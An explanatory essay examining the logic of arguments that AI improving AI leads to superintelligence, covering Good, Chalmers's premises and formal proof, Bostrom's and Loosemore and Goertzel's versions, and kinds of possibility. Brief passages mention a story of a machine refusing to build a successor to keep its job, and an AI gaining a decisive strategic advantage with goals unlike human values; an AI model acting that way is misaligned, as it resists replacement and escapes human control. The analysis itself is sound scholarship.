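# The logical structure of arguments from recursive self-improvement to superintelligence

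## What is the argument that AI improving AI leads to superintelligence?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build more capable AI, which is then better at building AI. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that this process would quickly raise machine intelligence far above the human level. They call the rapid rise an intelligence explosion and the resulting machines superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in 1965, and most later versions, whether sympathetic or critical, start from it.

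The idea remained theoretical for more than half a century, as *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recounts, but several companies now pursue it openly, including one named Recursive. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes a race between developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI to automate AI research. As of December 2026, AI does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous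 pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. AI researchers disagree about whether any of this will lead to an intelligence explosion, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports.

### Good's argument

Good trained as a mathematician at Cambridge, worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park and was a friend of Alan Turing, according to CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. Most of his paper concerns memory, meaning and networks of neurons in the brain. The argument takes up three sentences near the beginning. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in four steps:

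1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines".
4. Once it could do so, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

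Good also concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition affects whether people would benefit, not whether the explosion would occur.

Steps 1 and 2 together imply most of step 3, because a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity must far surpass every person at designing machines. But the argument needs the new machines to be better than the machine that designs them, and the phrase "even better machines" doesn't specify that. Chalmers (2010) fills this gap in *The Singularity* by arguing that if people designed the first machine, it is one of the machines people can design, so a machine that can improve on the best human design can also improve on itself.

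The argument relies heavily on the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which cannot show that such a machine is possible. Good addressed that question separately, in reply to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because having children is an easier way to produce human brains. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, but he gave no calculation to support that figure.

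Step 3 describes a capacity ("could design"), while step 4 makes a prediction ("there would then unquestionably be"), and a machine might not use a capacity it has. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. This deals with the fear of replacement, but it again describes only what the machine could do. The machine, or somebody else, must still want it to have the new equipment.

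The argument assumes that machines able to design better machines will actually do so. In an earlier version, a lecture at IBM titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) relied on people to set a good enough machine to work on a better one, after which an explosion "will clearly occur". Chalmers states the assumption as a condition. "If every machine in turn does what it is capable of", a sequence of ever more intelligent machines should follow. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, went further and asserted that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. This may well be right, but it is a claim about governments and firms, and one could reject it while accepting all of Good's reasoning about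 design.

The argument is missing more than a motive. Each new machine must also be able to design a better one, as the first did, because a single improvement would not be an explosion. The gains must also add up to something large. If each improvement is much smaller than the one before, even a long series could end close to where it began.

### Premises, conditionals and a failed date

A few terms from logic make it easier to say where such an argument is weak. Premises are the statements an argument starts from, and the conclusion is the statement it is meant to establish. This example is adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001): if Ann touches that wire, she will get a shock; Ann touches the wire; so she will get a shock. The first premise is a conditional, a statement of the form "if A, then C", where A is the antecedent and C is the consequent.

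*Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound when it is valid and all its premises are true. If the wire is dead, the argument about Ann is still valid, but it is unsound because the conditional is false. Ann may still get a shock from a different wire. Similarly, a flaw in the argument from recursive self-improvement would not show that superintelligence will never come, because people might reach it without AI doing any of the research.

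Good's four-step argument is not valid, because the first three steps could all be true while a capable machine sits unused. Adding the missing assumptions as premises fixes this, as Chalmers does in his three-premise formal version. Stating the assumptions makes them easier for critics to find, but does not make them true.

Good's claim is a conditional: if people build an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion will follow. He also thought it "more probable than not" that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century. They did not, and they still have not. This counts against his judgement of how hard the task was, but it does not refute the conditional. Similarly, the warning that Ann will get a shock if she touches the wire is not refuted if she never touches it, only if she touches it and gets no shock. Philosophers disagree about what makes a conditional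 true when its antecedent is false, but they do not take the false antecedent alone to make it false. On one theory the conditional is then automatically true, and on others its truth depends on such things as whether the wire is live.

Chalmers lists several predicted dates besides Good's, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky later disowned, and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence, which is still open. The missed dates are a fair reason to distrust the forecasters. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further. It counts sixty years without empirical validation as evidence against an intelligence explosion, and adds that no AI architecture has ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help. But Good's conditional is about what happens after an ultraintelligent machine exists, and it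 hasn't been tested because no such machine has been built. The observation counts more against anyone who expects weaker systems to start the process, since weaker systems have existed for some time. The paper also reports no inflection point in AI progress, but METR's estimate of November 2026 has made that claim out of date, at least for one company and for well-defined tasks.

Nobody has been able to test the claim that if AI can improve AI, superintelligence will follow, so the fact that it hasn't failed a test doesn't support it. Any support must come from reasons to expect that AI improving AI would lead to superintelligence.

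### Levels of AI, and what counts as self-improvement

"Human-level" and "superintelligent" mean different things to different writers. Chalmers fixed three levels, which he labelled AI, AI+ and AI++.

| Level | Chalmers's label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | AI | At least as intelligent as an average human |
| Above-human AI | AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human |
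| Superintelligence | AI++ | At least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse |

The first row compares AI with the average person and the second with the most intelligent person, so a system as able as a gifted physicist is still only human-level AI. The third definition is an analogy that assumes mice, people and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers makes this assumption for simplicity and acknowledges that others may question it. Labels also vary between authors. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses "super-intelligence" for the second level and "hyper-intelligent" for the third.

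Good's ultraintelligent machine does not fit neatly into the table. It far surpasses everyone at everything, whereas above-human AI need only be somewhat more intelligent than the most intelligent person. An argument that starts from above-human AI must therefore reach the same conclusion from a smaller lead over human designers. Good's definition is also stronger than his argument requires, because the argument uses only the machine's ability to design machines. A system that was superb at AI research and mediocre at poetry would work just as well.

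In recursive self-improvement, a first AI system helps to create a second, the second helps to create a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. The phrase suggests a program that rewrites its own code, which is what some of the early literature had in mind, but it is now used more broadly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts cases where people still do almost all the work as well as cases where AI does all of it, and cases where an AI system builds an entirely new system as well as cases where it modifies its own files. In every case, the systems must get better at AI research, not just at some other task. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Yudkowsky the distinction between improving a system's performance at some task and improving its capacity to improve. For example, a translation program that gets better at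 translating has improved its performance but not its capacity to improve.

As Ord uses the term, recursive self-improvement may lead to an intelligence explosion, may only multiply the speed of progress by some factor, or may fizzle out after a few rounds. The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic would already count as recursive self-improvement in this sense. Evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun therefore does not settle whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

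### Faster, more numerous or more intelligent

A computer can improve on a human thinker by doing the same thinking faster. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is human in quality but much faster, and contrasted it with a strong form that differs in the quality of its thought. He illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. Most people would guess not. Chalmers draws the same distinction in his definitions, under which a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence.

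Speed still matters, however. Vinge uses a ratio of a million to one when discussing whether people could confine a machine that thinks faster than they do. At that speed, a machine would do about 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. A machine researcher no more intelligent than its human colleagues might transform a field at that rate, although experiments that take a month would still take a month.

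Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computational resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. Chalmers holds that either could in principle occur without the other, though they would reinforce each other if they occurred together. The best-known argument for a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985, is that faster machines would shorten the time needed to design the next ones.

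Several recent models of an "intelligence explosion" do not represent intelligence. They track how efficiently AI uses computing power, which determines how much AI labour a given stock of computers can supply. Ord points out that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, in which the workforce grows but its members need not become more intelligent. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound because the AI could also work on raising its intelligence. That is reasonable if raising intelligence is possible, which a model of labour cannot show.

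The word "singularity" has gathered up all these ideas and a few others. Chalmers distinguishes three senses:

- In the loose sense it means technological change that becomes ever more rapid and has unpredictable consequences.
- In the moderate sense it means an intelligence explosion by Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not speed also explodes and whether or not anything goes to infinity.
- In the strict sense it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite.

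Chalmers adopts the moderate sense. The loose one is older. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity", and observes that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman minds. Evidence that technology is changing faster every year supports only the loose claim. Physical limits are an objection to the strict claim but not to the moderate one, since a process that stops at a physical limit may stop far above human intelligence. Chalmers and Hutter both accept that physics probably rules out the strict, infinite version, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in it.

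## What are the premises, and does the conclusion follow from them?

Good left out several assumptions that his conclusion needs, and Chalmers wrote them out as premises. His shortest version has two: there will be above-human AI, and if there is above-human AI, there will be superintelligence. He then broke the route to above-human AI into two steps and added qualifications about timing and about what could go wrong:

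1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be above-human AI (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is above-human AI, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. So there will be superintelligence (before too long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers calls the three premises the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. A defeater is anything, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of motive, that stops a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" is the sum of the three periods. Many advocates of the argument had predicted superintelligence within decades, so Chalmers deliberately chose longer periods. If human-level AI arrived 150 years after he wrote and each later step took 50 years,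 superintelligence would come in 2260 and his conclusion would still be true.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premises 1 and 2 together imply above-human AI, and adding premise 3 implies superintelligence. The premises' qualifications carry over to the conclusion, which holds only if no defeater intervenes at any of the three stages.

Chalmers defends premise 1 by appealing to brain emulation and evolution, and premise 2 by arguing that people will build human-level AI with an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve. Recursive self-improvement enters at premise 3, which has its own supporting argument.

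### From one better machine to a long series

Suppose that above-human AI exists. Chalmers calls the first such system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and he counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another only if it leads by at least δ. AI₂ is a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁. AI₃ is related to AI₂ in the same way, and so on. The argument then runs:

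1. If above-human AI exists, AI₁ exists.
2. If any system AIₙ in the series exists, then absent defeaters the next one, AIₙ₊₁, will exist.
3. If the series continues for every n, there will be superintelligence.

Step 1 is true by definition. The whole series follows from steps 1 and 2 by mathematical induction, the rule that if a statement is true of 1, and is true of the next whole number whenever it is true of one, then it is true of every whole number from 1 upwards.

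Step 2 rests on the claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could. Suppose that the best human designers score 100 on some measure of intelligence and that the best system they can build, AI₁, scores 110, so that δ is 10. By this claim, AI₁ can build a system that beats the best human creation by at least 10, so AI₂ can score 120. AI₂ can then beat the best that AI₁ could build by 10, so AI₃ can score 130. Absent defeaters, each system uses its capacity and the series continues.

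The argument includes a fixed margin because it isn't enough for each system to be better than the last. If the gains were 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, every system would be more intelligent than its creator, but none would reach 120. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection against Chalmers. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes a similar objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that an AI system might improve itself infinitely many times while the total change in its intelligence stayed bounded.

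In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers said that McDermott had overlooked the definition of the series. A gain smaller than δ does not produce a new member, so the series in the example above would stop at AI₁. This is correct, but it only moves the objection from step 3 to step 2, where a critic can ask why the gains should never fall below δ. Chalmers accepts that step 2 is open to this question.

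Shrinking gains do not always prevent superintelligence, however. Ord proves that for capability to pass every finite level, the gains must add up to more than any finite number, which he calls the boundlessness condition. It is the right condition for a singularity in the strict sense, where capability becomes infinite. Superintelligence is less demanding, because it lies at some finite level. Suppose it lies at 10,000, a hundred times the human score:

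| Gain in each generation | Limit that the score approaches | Generations needed to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 every time | None | 990 |
| 10% of the current score: 10, 11, 12.1, … | None | 49 |
| 10, 5, 2.5, …, halving each time | 120 | Never reaches it |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, …, or 10 divided by the generation's number | None | A number with 430 digits |
| 10, 9.99, 9.98, …, shrinking by 0.1% each time | 10,100 | 4,603 |

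Whether the series reaches superintelligence depends on whether the gains stay large enough for long enough, not on whether they have a limit. In the fourth row the gains have no limit, but reaching superintelligence would take more generations than any real process could last. The series in the last row reaches it even though its gains are limited.

### The formal version

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that anybody can measure it across humans and machines. Chalmers therefore gave a second version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It uses two capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as programming ability. H is something people care about for other reasons, such as the ability to do science. The version needs some definitions:

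- G(x) is a positive number that measures how much of the capacity a system x has.
- G′(x), read "G prime of x", is the highest value of G that x can give to a system it creates. If a team with a G of 100 can build systems with a G of up to 110, the team's G′ is 110.
- G strictly tracks G′ if a rise in G always brings at least a proportionate rise in G′. In symbols, whenever G(a) > G(b), G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
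- G loosely tracks H if a high enough G guarantees any chosen level of H. For every level y of H there is a level x of G such that systems with G above x have H above y, and such systems must be possible.
- A system is downstream from people if a chain of creations leads from people to it and G rises at every link.

There are two premises. The first is that G is self-amplifying relative to people. This means that people can create a system with a higher G than their own, and that G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream from them. The second is that G loosely tracks H in those systems. The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels. The proof goes as follows:

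1. Call people AI₀. By the first premise, G′(AI₀) > G(AI₀), so people can create a system AI₁ with a higher G than their own. Let δ now stand for the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
2. Because AI₁ has a higher G than AI₀, strict tracking applies to the pair, and G′(AI₁)/G′(AI₀) ≥ δ. So G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
3. People created AI₁, so the best system they can create is at least as good as AI₁. In symbols, G′(AI₀) ≥ G(AI₁). Together with line 2, this gives G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁).
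4. So AI₁ can create a system AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δ × G(AI₁).
5. The reasoning in lines 2 to 4 works again for AI₂ and its creator AI₁, and for every later pair. By induction, G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀).
6. Because δ is greater than 1, δⁿ eventually exceeds any number. Absent defeaters, each system uses its capacity, so G reaches any level one cares to name.
7. Choose any level of H. By the second premise some level of G guarantees it, and by line 6 some system reaches that level of G. So H also reaches any level.

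The proof works. Chalmers leaves line 3 unstated, and line 2 requires counting people as downstream from themselves, but both are easy to grant.

Strict tracking is a stronger assumption than it may seem. Rearranging its inequality gives G′(a)/G(a) ≥ G′(b)/G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b). The ratio G′/G is the factor by which the best system a designer can build surpasses the designer, and strict tracking requires that this factor never fall below its starting value. If people can build systems 10% better than themselves, every later system must be able to build one at least 10% better than itself. Strict tracking can therefore fail even when better systems are better designers. Suppose that people, at 100, can build systems up to 110, and that a system at 110 can build systems up to 120. The system is a better designer than people are, but its factor is only about 1.09, compared with 1.10 for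 people.

Yet if the scores in that example kept rising by 10, they would still reach 10,000 after 990 generations. The formal version, in which δ is a ratio, therefore assumes more than the earlier version, in which δ is a difference. It also assumes more than its proof uses. The proof works if every system in the series can outdo itself by at least some fixed factor greater than 1. The improvement factor could fall from 1.5 to 1.1 and stay there, which would violate strict tracking, and G would still grow without limit. Showing that returns to intelligence diminish therefore does not refute the conclusion unless they diminish far enough, and early enough, to stop the series short of superintelligence.

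Nobody yet knows whether real systems meet even the weaker condition. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration, and leaves it to future research to find out whether they compound.

A parody that a teacher suggested to Chalmers at a discussion in Berkeley shows that validity alone proves little. A superteacher is someone whom people have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. If G is teaching ability, the formal proof applies word for word. Few people would expect a teaching explosion, so presumably one of the premises is false. Perhaps nobody can train a superteacher, or perhaps a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils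 who are 10% better, because the human brain has a limited capacity to learn. Chalmers suggests both answers, and notes that a defender of the AI argument can say AI design differs from teaching in these respects. The defender then has to give reasons for this difference, because the form of the argument doesn't provide them.

### An example at 10% per generation

Suppose that people can build a system 10% better than themselves at building AI, and that every later system can do the same. G is then 2.6 times the human level after 10 generations, nearly 11 times after 25, and first passes 100 times after 49. In general, a hundredfold rise takes log 100 / log δ generations, rounded up. For a δ of 1.1, the quotient is 48.3, which rounds up to 49.

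The number of generations depends heavily on the size of each gain. A hundredfold rise takes 463 generations at 1% per generation, but 7 if each system is twice as good as its creator. The number also depends on how closely G is connected with what people care about. Chalmers considers a case in which a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, which would take 73 generations at 10% per generation.

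The proof does not specify how long each generation takes. If each takes one year, 49 generations fit within the "decades" that the amplification premise requires, but if each takes ten, they need 490 years. The premise would then be false as stated, even though every line of the proof was correct. To get the timing, Chalmers separately assumes that above-human AI will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

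### Weaker assumptions that would be enough

The premises as stated cover all systems downstream from people and an unlimited number of generations. Chalmers thinks weaker premises would be enough for the argument, and he lists several ways to weaken them.

The most useful version of the argument stops the series once it reaches its target. If a hundredfold rise in G is enough for superintelligence and each gain is 10%, then G needs to be self-amplifying for only 49 generations. The objection that growth cannot continue forever works against this version only if growth must end before the 49th generation.

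Chalmers also allows the premises to hold for only one kind of system, such as a particular architecture. People must be able to build the first system of that kind, and each system must be able to build a better one of the same kind. This makes the argument harder to refute by example, because a critic who shows that one approach to AI reaches a dead end has ruled out only that approach. But defenders must now give some reason to believe that a suitable kind exists, which is difficult to do without naming it.

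The link between G and H can also be looser. A high G could bring the ability to create other systems with H, rather than H itself. In Chalmers's example, a system that designs AI brilliantly need not be happy itself, but it might be able to design happy systems. Alternatively, G and H might amplify each other, so that high values of both lead to higher values of each, even if G alone would not be self-amplifying.

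Finally, the series could start below the human level. A system much less intelligent than a person might be able to improve itself or design a better successor, and the same process would then lead through human-level AI to superintelligence. Chalmers gives the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, but notes that nobody had implemented it. He thinks people are the clearest case of a system that could start such a series, and that it is far from obvious that anything less intelligent could. If something could, the argument would not need the equivalence and extension premises. This version fits the present situation better than the others, because developers already build new models with the help of AI that is weaker than people in some respects and stronger in others.

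### Bostrom's argument as Benthall reconstructs it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains one of the best-known later versions of the argument, spread over several chapters. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, condensed it into numbered propositions in order to criticise it. Slightly shortened, the main ones are:

1. A system that is sufficiently more intelligent than others will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world.
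2. A system that undergoes an intelligence explosion is likely to gain such an advantage.
3. The rate at which intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
4. If a system works on its own intelligence, its optimization power grows with its intelligence, and growth accelerates rapidly if recalcitrance is low enough.
5. Any intelligent system will have or develop the goal of raising its own intelligence, as a means to its other goals.
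6. A machine's goals are unlikely to match human values.
7. Recalcitrance is likely to be lower for machines than for people.

Thorstad (2024) explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed for one more unit of intelligence.

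Bostrom's conclusion that AI poses a great risk to humanity goes well beyond Chalmers's conclusion and needs the extra propositions about power and values. Propositions 3, 4, 5 and 7 serve the same function as the amplification premise. Chalmers counts a lack of motive as a possible defeater and sets it aside, whereas Bostrom asserts in proposition 5 that the motive will exist.

As stated, these propositions do not entail an explosion. Proposition 4 requires recalcitrance to be low enough, but under proposition 7 it is only likely to be lower than it is for people, which could still be too high. The result is also weaker because propositions 2, 6 and 7 are all statements of probability. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be 51%.

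Proposition 3 is the equation dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimization power and R is recalcitrance. Benthall follows Bostrom in assuming that O = aI + b, where aI is the system's own contribution and b is a constant contribution from outside researchers. If R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, so constant recalcitrance plays much the same role here as strict tracking does in the formal version. But Benthall points out that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence, as the easy improvements run out. If it rises linearly, so that R = cI + d, the equation becomes dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d). The rate of growth then approaches the constant a/c as I increases, and Benthall concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion.

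This is right about the long run, but growth at a constant rate still passes every finite level. If a/c is 10 points a year, a system that starts at the human score of 100 reaches 10,000 in roughly 990 years. So the model counts against the claim that superintelligence comes soon after above-human AI, but not against the claim that it comes eventually. The slowdown may also come too late to matter. While I is well below d/c, recalcitrance is nearly constant and growth is close to exponential. If d/c is a thousand times the human level, the system becomes superintelligent before its growth slows to a nearly constant rate. A reply to *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall's online post announcing the paper, argues similarly that recalcitrance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence in the range of interest, and that Benthall gives little reason to think it does.

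Benthall argues from an analysis of prediction, which he takes to be part of any intelligent task. He models the AI as an agent that uses Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to update its beliefs on new data. Such an agent could predict better in four ways. It could calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior beliefs, but these are by definition the beliefs it did not learn, so it has no intelligent way to choose them. Finally, it could obtain better data, which it has to collect from the world. Benthall concludes that a system cannot bring about an explosion by rewriting its own algorithms, and would mainly need better hardware and data.

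Several readers replied that even if there is a limit, it need not be near the human level. Another objected that good reasoning consists largely of finding workable approximations when data and memory are scarce, which leaves more room for improvement than the model suggests. Benthall says that the argument is not decisive. The argument is strongest against a program that edits its own code on a fixed computer with fixed data. It does not rule out recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, which includes designing chips, running experiments and collecting data.

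### Loosemore and Goertzel's version

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) leave aside whether people can build human-level AI and ask what happens if they do. They start from a "self-understanding, human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a higher standard than Chalmers's human-level AI. Such a machine must be able to understand its own design and compete with the best human researchers; being able to run a household would not be enough. They define the explosion as beginning on the day such a machine starts work in an AI laboratory. They therefore assume most of what the extension premise is supposed to establish.

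Their target is a system 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. They say a machine at the upper end could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. They set no strict deadline for reaching the target, and would call it an explosion of sorts even if it took a century.

"Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable" argues that none of the possible bottlenecks listed by the futurist Anders Sandberg would stop an explosion, but it does not derive the explosion from premises. According to the paper, investment would be plentiful because governments and firms would compete for the technology. A shortage of suitable hardware would slow only the early stages, since hardware gets cheaper and people can copy a trained AI but not a trained scientist. If the software proved too complex to improve, the AI could still run the same software on faster machines.

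Loosemore and Goertzel observe that laboratories complain about the cost and scarcity of researchers, not about the slowness of nature. They argue that it would be a coincidence if science had reached the limits of both at once. Experiments may not be the main constraint today, but a thousandfold increase in thinking speed could very quickly make them so. If a project takes nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from twelve months to about three, a fourfold gain. Loosemore and Goertzel reply that cleverer researchers would also find quicker experiments, though they admit that nobody can know in advance how much quicker.

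This kind of argument can miss an obstacle that nobody has thought of, and Loosemore and Goertzel concede that even a small, unforeseen factor could determine the pace. Their repeated appeal to faster hardware also changes the conclusion. Chalmers does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence, so a human-level mind running a thousand times faster would meet their target without being superintelligent in his sense. Their conclusion is therefore easier to support than his, though such a mind would still transform science.

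### Where a critic can object

Chalmers wrote the argument out so that anyone who rejected its conclusion would have to choose a premise to reject. He judged the attempt a partial success. Of the 26 commentaries a journal published on his paper, about seven were wholly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with the argument in detail. None of the 26 concentrated on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Strict tracking is the exact form of this thesis. Chalmers thinks the argument may depend largely on the thesis, and Thorstad later made it a central target of his criticism. The table lists the assumptions of both of Chalmers's versions of the argument, with the main ways to deny each.

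| Premise | What it assumes | How a critic could deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | People can build human-level AI within centuries | Human thought depends on something that people cannot reproduce in a machine, or not in that time |
| Extension | People will build human-level AI by a method they can easily improve | The method stalls at the human level, as ever more exact copying of brains might |
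| A first step up (G′ > G for people) | People can build a system that is better than they are at building AI | People can build AI that surpasses them at other tasks but not at this one |
| Strict tracking, or proportionality | The factor by which a system can outdo itself never falls below its starting value | Returns diminish, the series meets a ceiling, or greater intelligence does not bring greater design ability |
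| Sufficient total gain | The gains add up to the whole distance between above-human AI and superintelligence | The gains run out too early, or a large rise on the chosen measure is a small rise in intelligence |
| Loose tracking | A high enough G brings a high level of the abilities people care about | AI becomes ever better at designing AI but not at science or other work |
| Absence of defeaters | Systems that can create better systems do so | A ban, a disaster, a shortage of resources or a lack of motive stops them |
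| "Soon after" | The necessary generations fit within decades | Each gain is too small, or each generation takes too long |

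## What do "can", "if" and "will" mean in the premises?

Chalmers's premises are about what will happen, but most of the reasons for believing them are about what can happen. For example, he uses facts about brains and evolution to predict that engineers will build human-level AI. A system that is possible in one sense of "can" may be impossible in another.

### Kinds of possibility

Someone who calls above-human AI possible might mean any of five things:

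| Kind of possibility | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The idea contains no contradiction | The laws of nature may forbid such a system |
| Physical | The laws of nature allow such a system | No technology may ever be able to produce it |
| Technological | Somebody could build it with knowledge and resources obtainable in the period in question | A particular laboratory or AI system may lack them |
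| A builder's ability | A particular laboratory or AI system could build it with what it has | The builder may never do so |
| Epistemic ("possible for all we know") | Nothing that people know rules it out | It may be impossible in every other sense |

In the first four rows, each kind of possibility implies the kinds above it but not the kinds below. Epistemic possibility is separate, because it depends on what people know. For example, for all most people know, the thousandth decimal digit of pi is 7, although it is 9 and it is not logically possible for it to be 7.

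The equivalence premise requires that human-level AI be technologically possible within centuries. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that people can build it. Chalmers tries to close this gap by arguing that evolution produced such intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He acknowledges that someone could resist this inference, for instance by holding that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck.

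The extension premise requires that whoever is building AI when it reaches the human level can improve the method. The amplification premise requires more, because every system in the series must be able to build a better one. Physical possibility does not guarantee this ability. Even if physicists proved that matter could support a mind a million times more capable than a human one, above-human AI might still be unable to design anything better than itself.

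Epistemic possibility is not enough for any of the three premises. It matters more for the modest conclusion that the subject deserves attention. In his reply to critics, Chalmers argues that if there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. But the 1% needs justification, and the fact that nobody has ruled out an explosion does not justify that figure or any other.

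### From "can" to "will"

A sentence such as "each system will design a better one" hides a step from ability to action. For a single generation, the step looks like this:

1. A system at level n exists.
2. It can build a system at level n + 1.
3. Nothing prevents it from doing so.
4. So it builds a system at level n + 1.

Without line 1, the argument establishes that each step would lead to the next, but not that the first step happens. Without line 2, the system might have every encouragement to build something better but not know how. Without line 3, it might be able to build something better but never do so, just as most couples who could have ten children don't.

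Line 3 has to rule out lack of motivation as well as obstacles. The underlying principle, which Chalmers gives in a footnote, is that someone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. He treats this link as a matter of definition. But the principle is not quite true of single attempts, because a good golfer who can sink a short putt, and wants to, sometimes misses on a calm day. It is more plausible when people can try repeatedly, as AI researchers usually can.

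The full argument repeats the step in every generation, so lines 2 and 3 must be true each time. A ban in the third generation or a war in the fortieth would end the series, however good the systems were at design.

### A better system for every system

Even if a better system is always possible, it does not follow that superintelligence is possible or that somebody will eventually build it.

Suppose that people score 100 and that AI systems can reach any score below 120. As in the earlier series of halving gains, a better system is always possible, yet no possible system is far above humans. It is therefore a mistake to infer that some possible system is far above humans because every system can be bettered. The inference reverses the order of "every" and "some", like concluding that somebody is everybody's mother because everybody has a mother. Chalmers's fixed margin avoids this mistake,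 but the premise that there is always a better system does not imply one.

The possibility of a better system also does not imply that anybody will build it. Similarly, every composer eventually stops writing symphonies, even though they could always write one more.

The same confusion can arise over resources. Even if for every generation there is some number of chips that would be enough to build the next, it does not follow that one fixed number is enough for every generation. If the first generation needs one warehouse of chips and each later one needs twice as many as the one before, the tenth needs 512 warehouses and the 49th needs about 281 trillion.

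### Does "absent defeaters" make the conclusion trivial?

Chalmers attaches "absent defeaters" to every premise, which invites an obvious objection. If the conclusion means only that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it, it is not worth arguing for, because the same is true of almost anything.

Chalmers agrees that his conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence. But he counts only things that stop systems from using abilities they have. Some are motivational, such as a ban or a lack of interest, and others are situational, such as a war. A limit to intelligence is neither. Suppose that nobody bans AI research, no disaster occurs and every system tries to outdo itself, but progress ends just above the human level. There would then be no superintelligence even though no defeater had intervened. The conclusion would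 be false in that case, so it is not trivially true.

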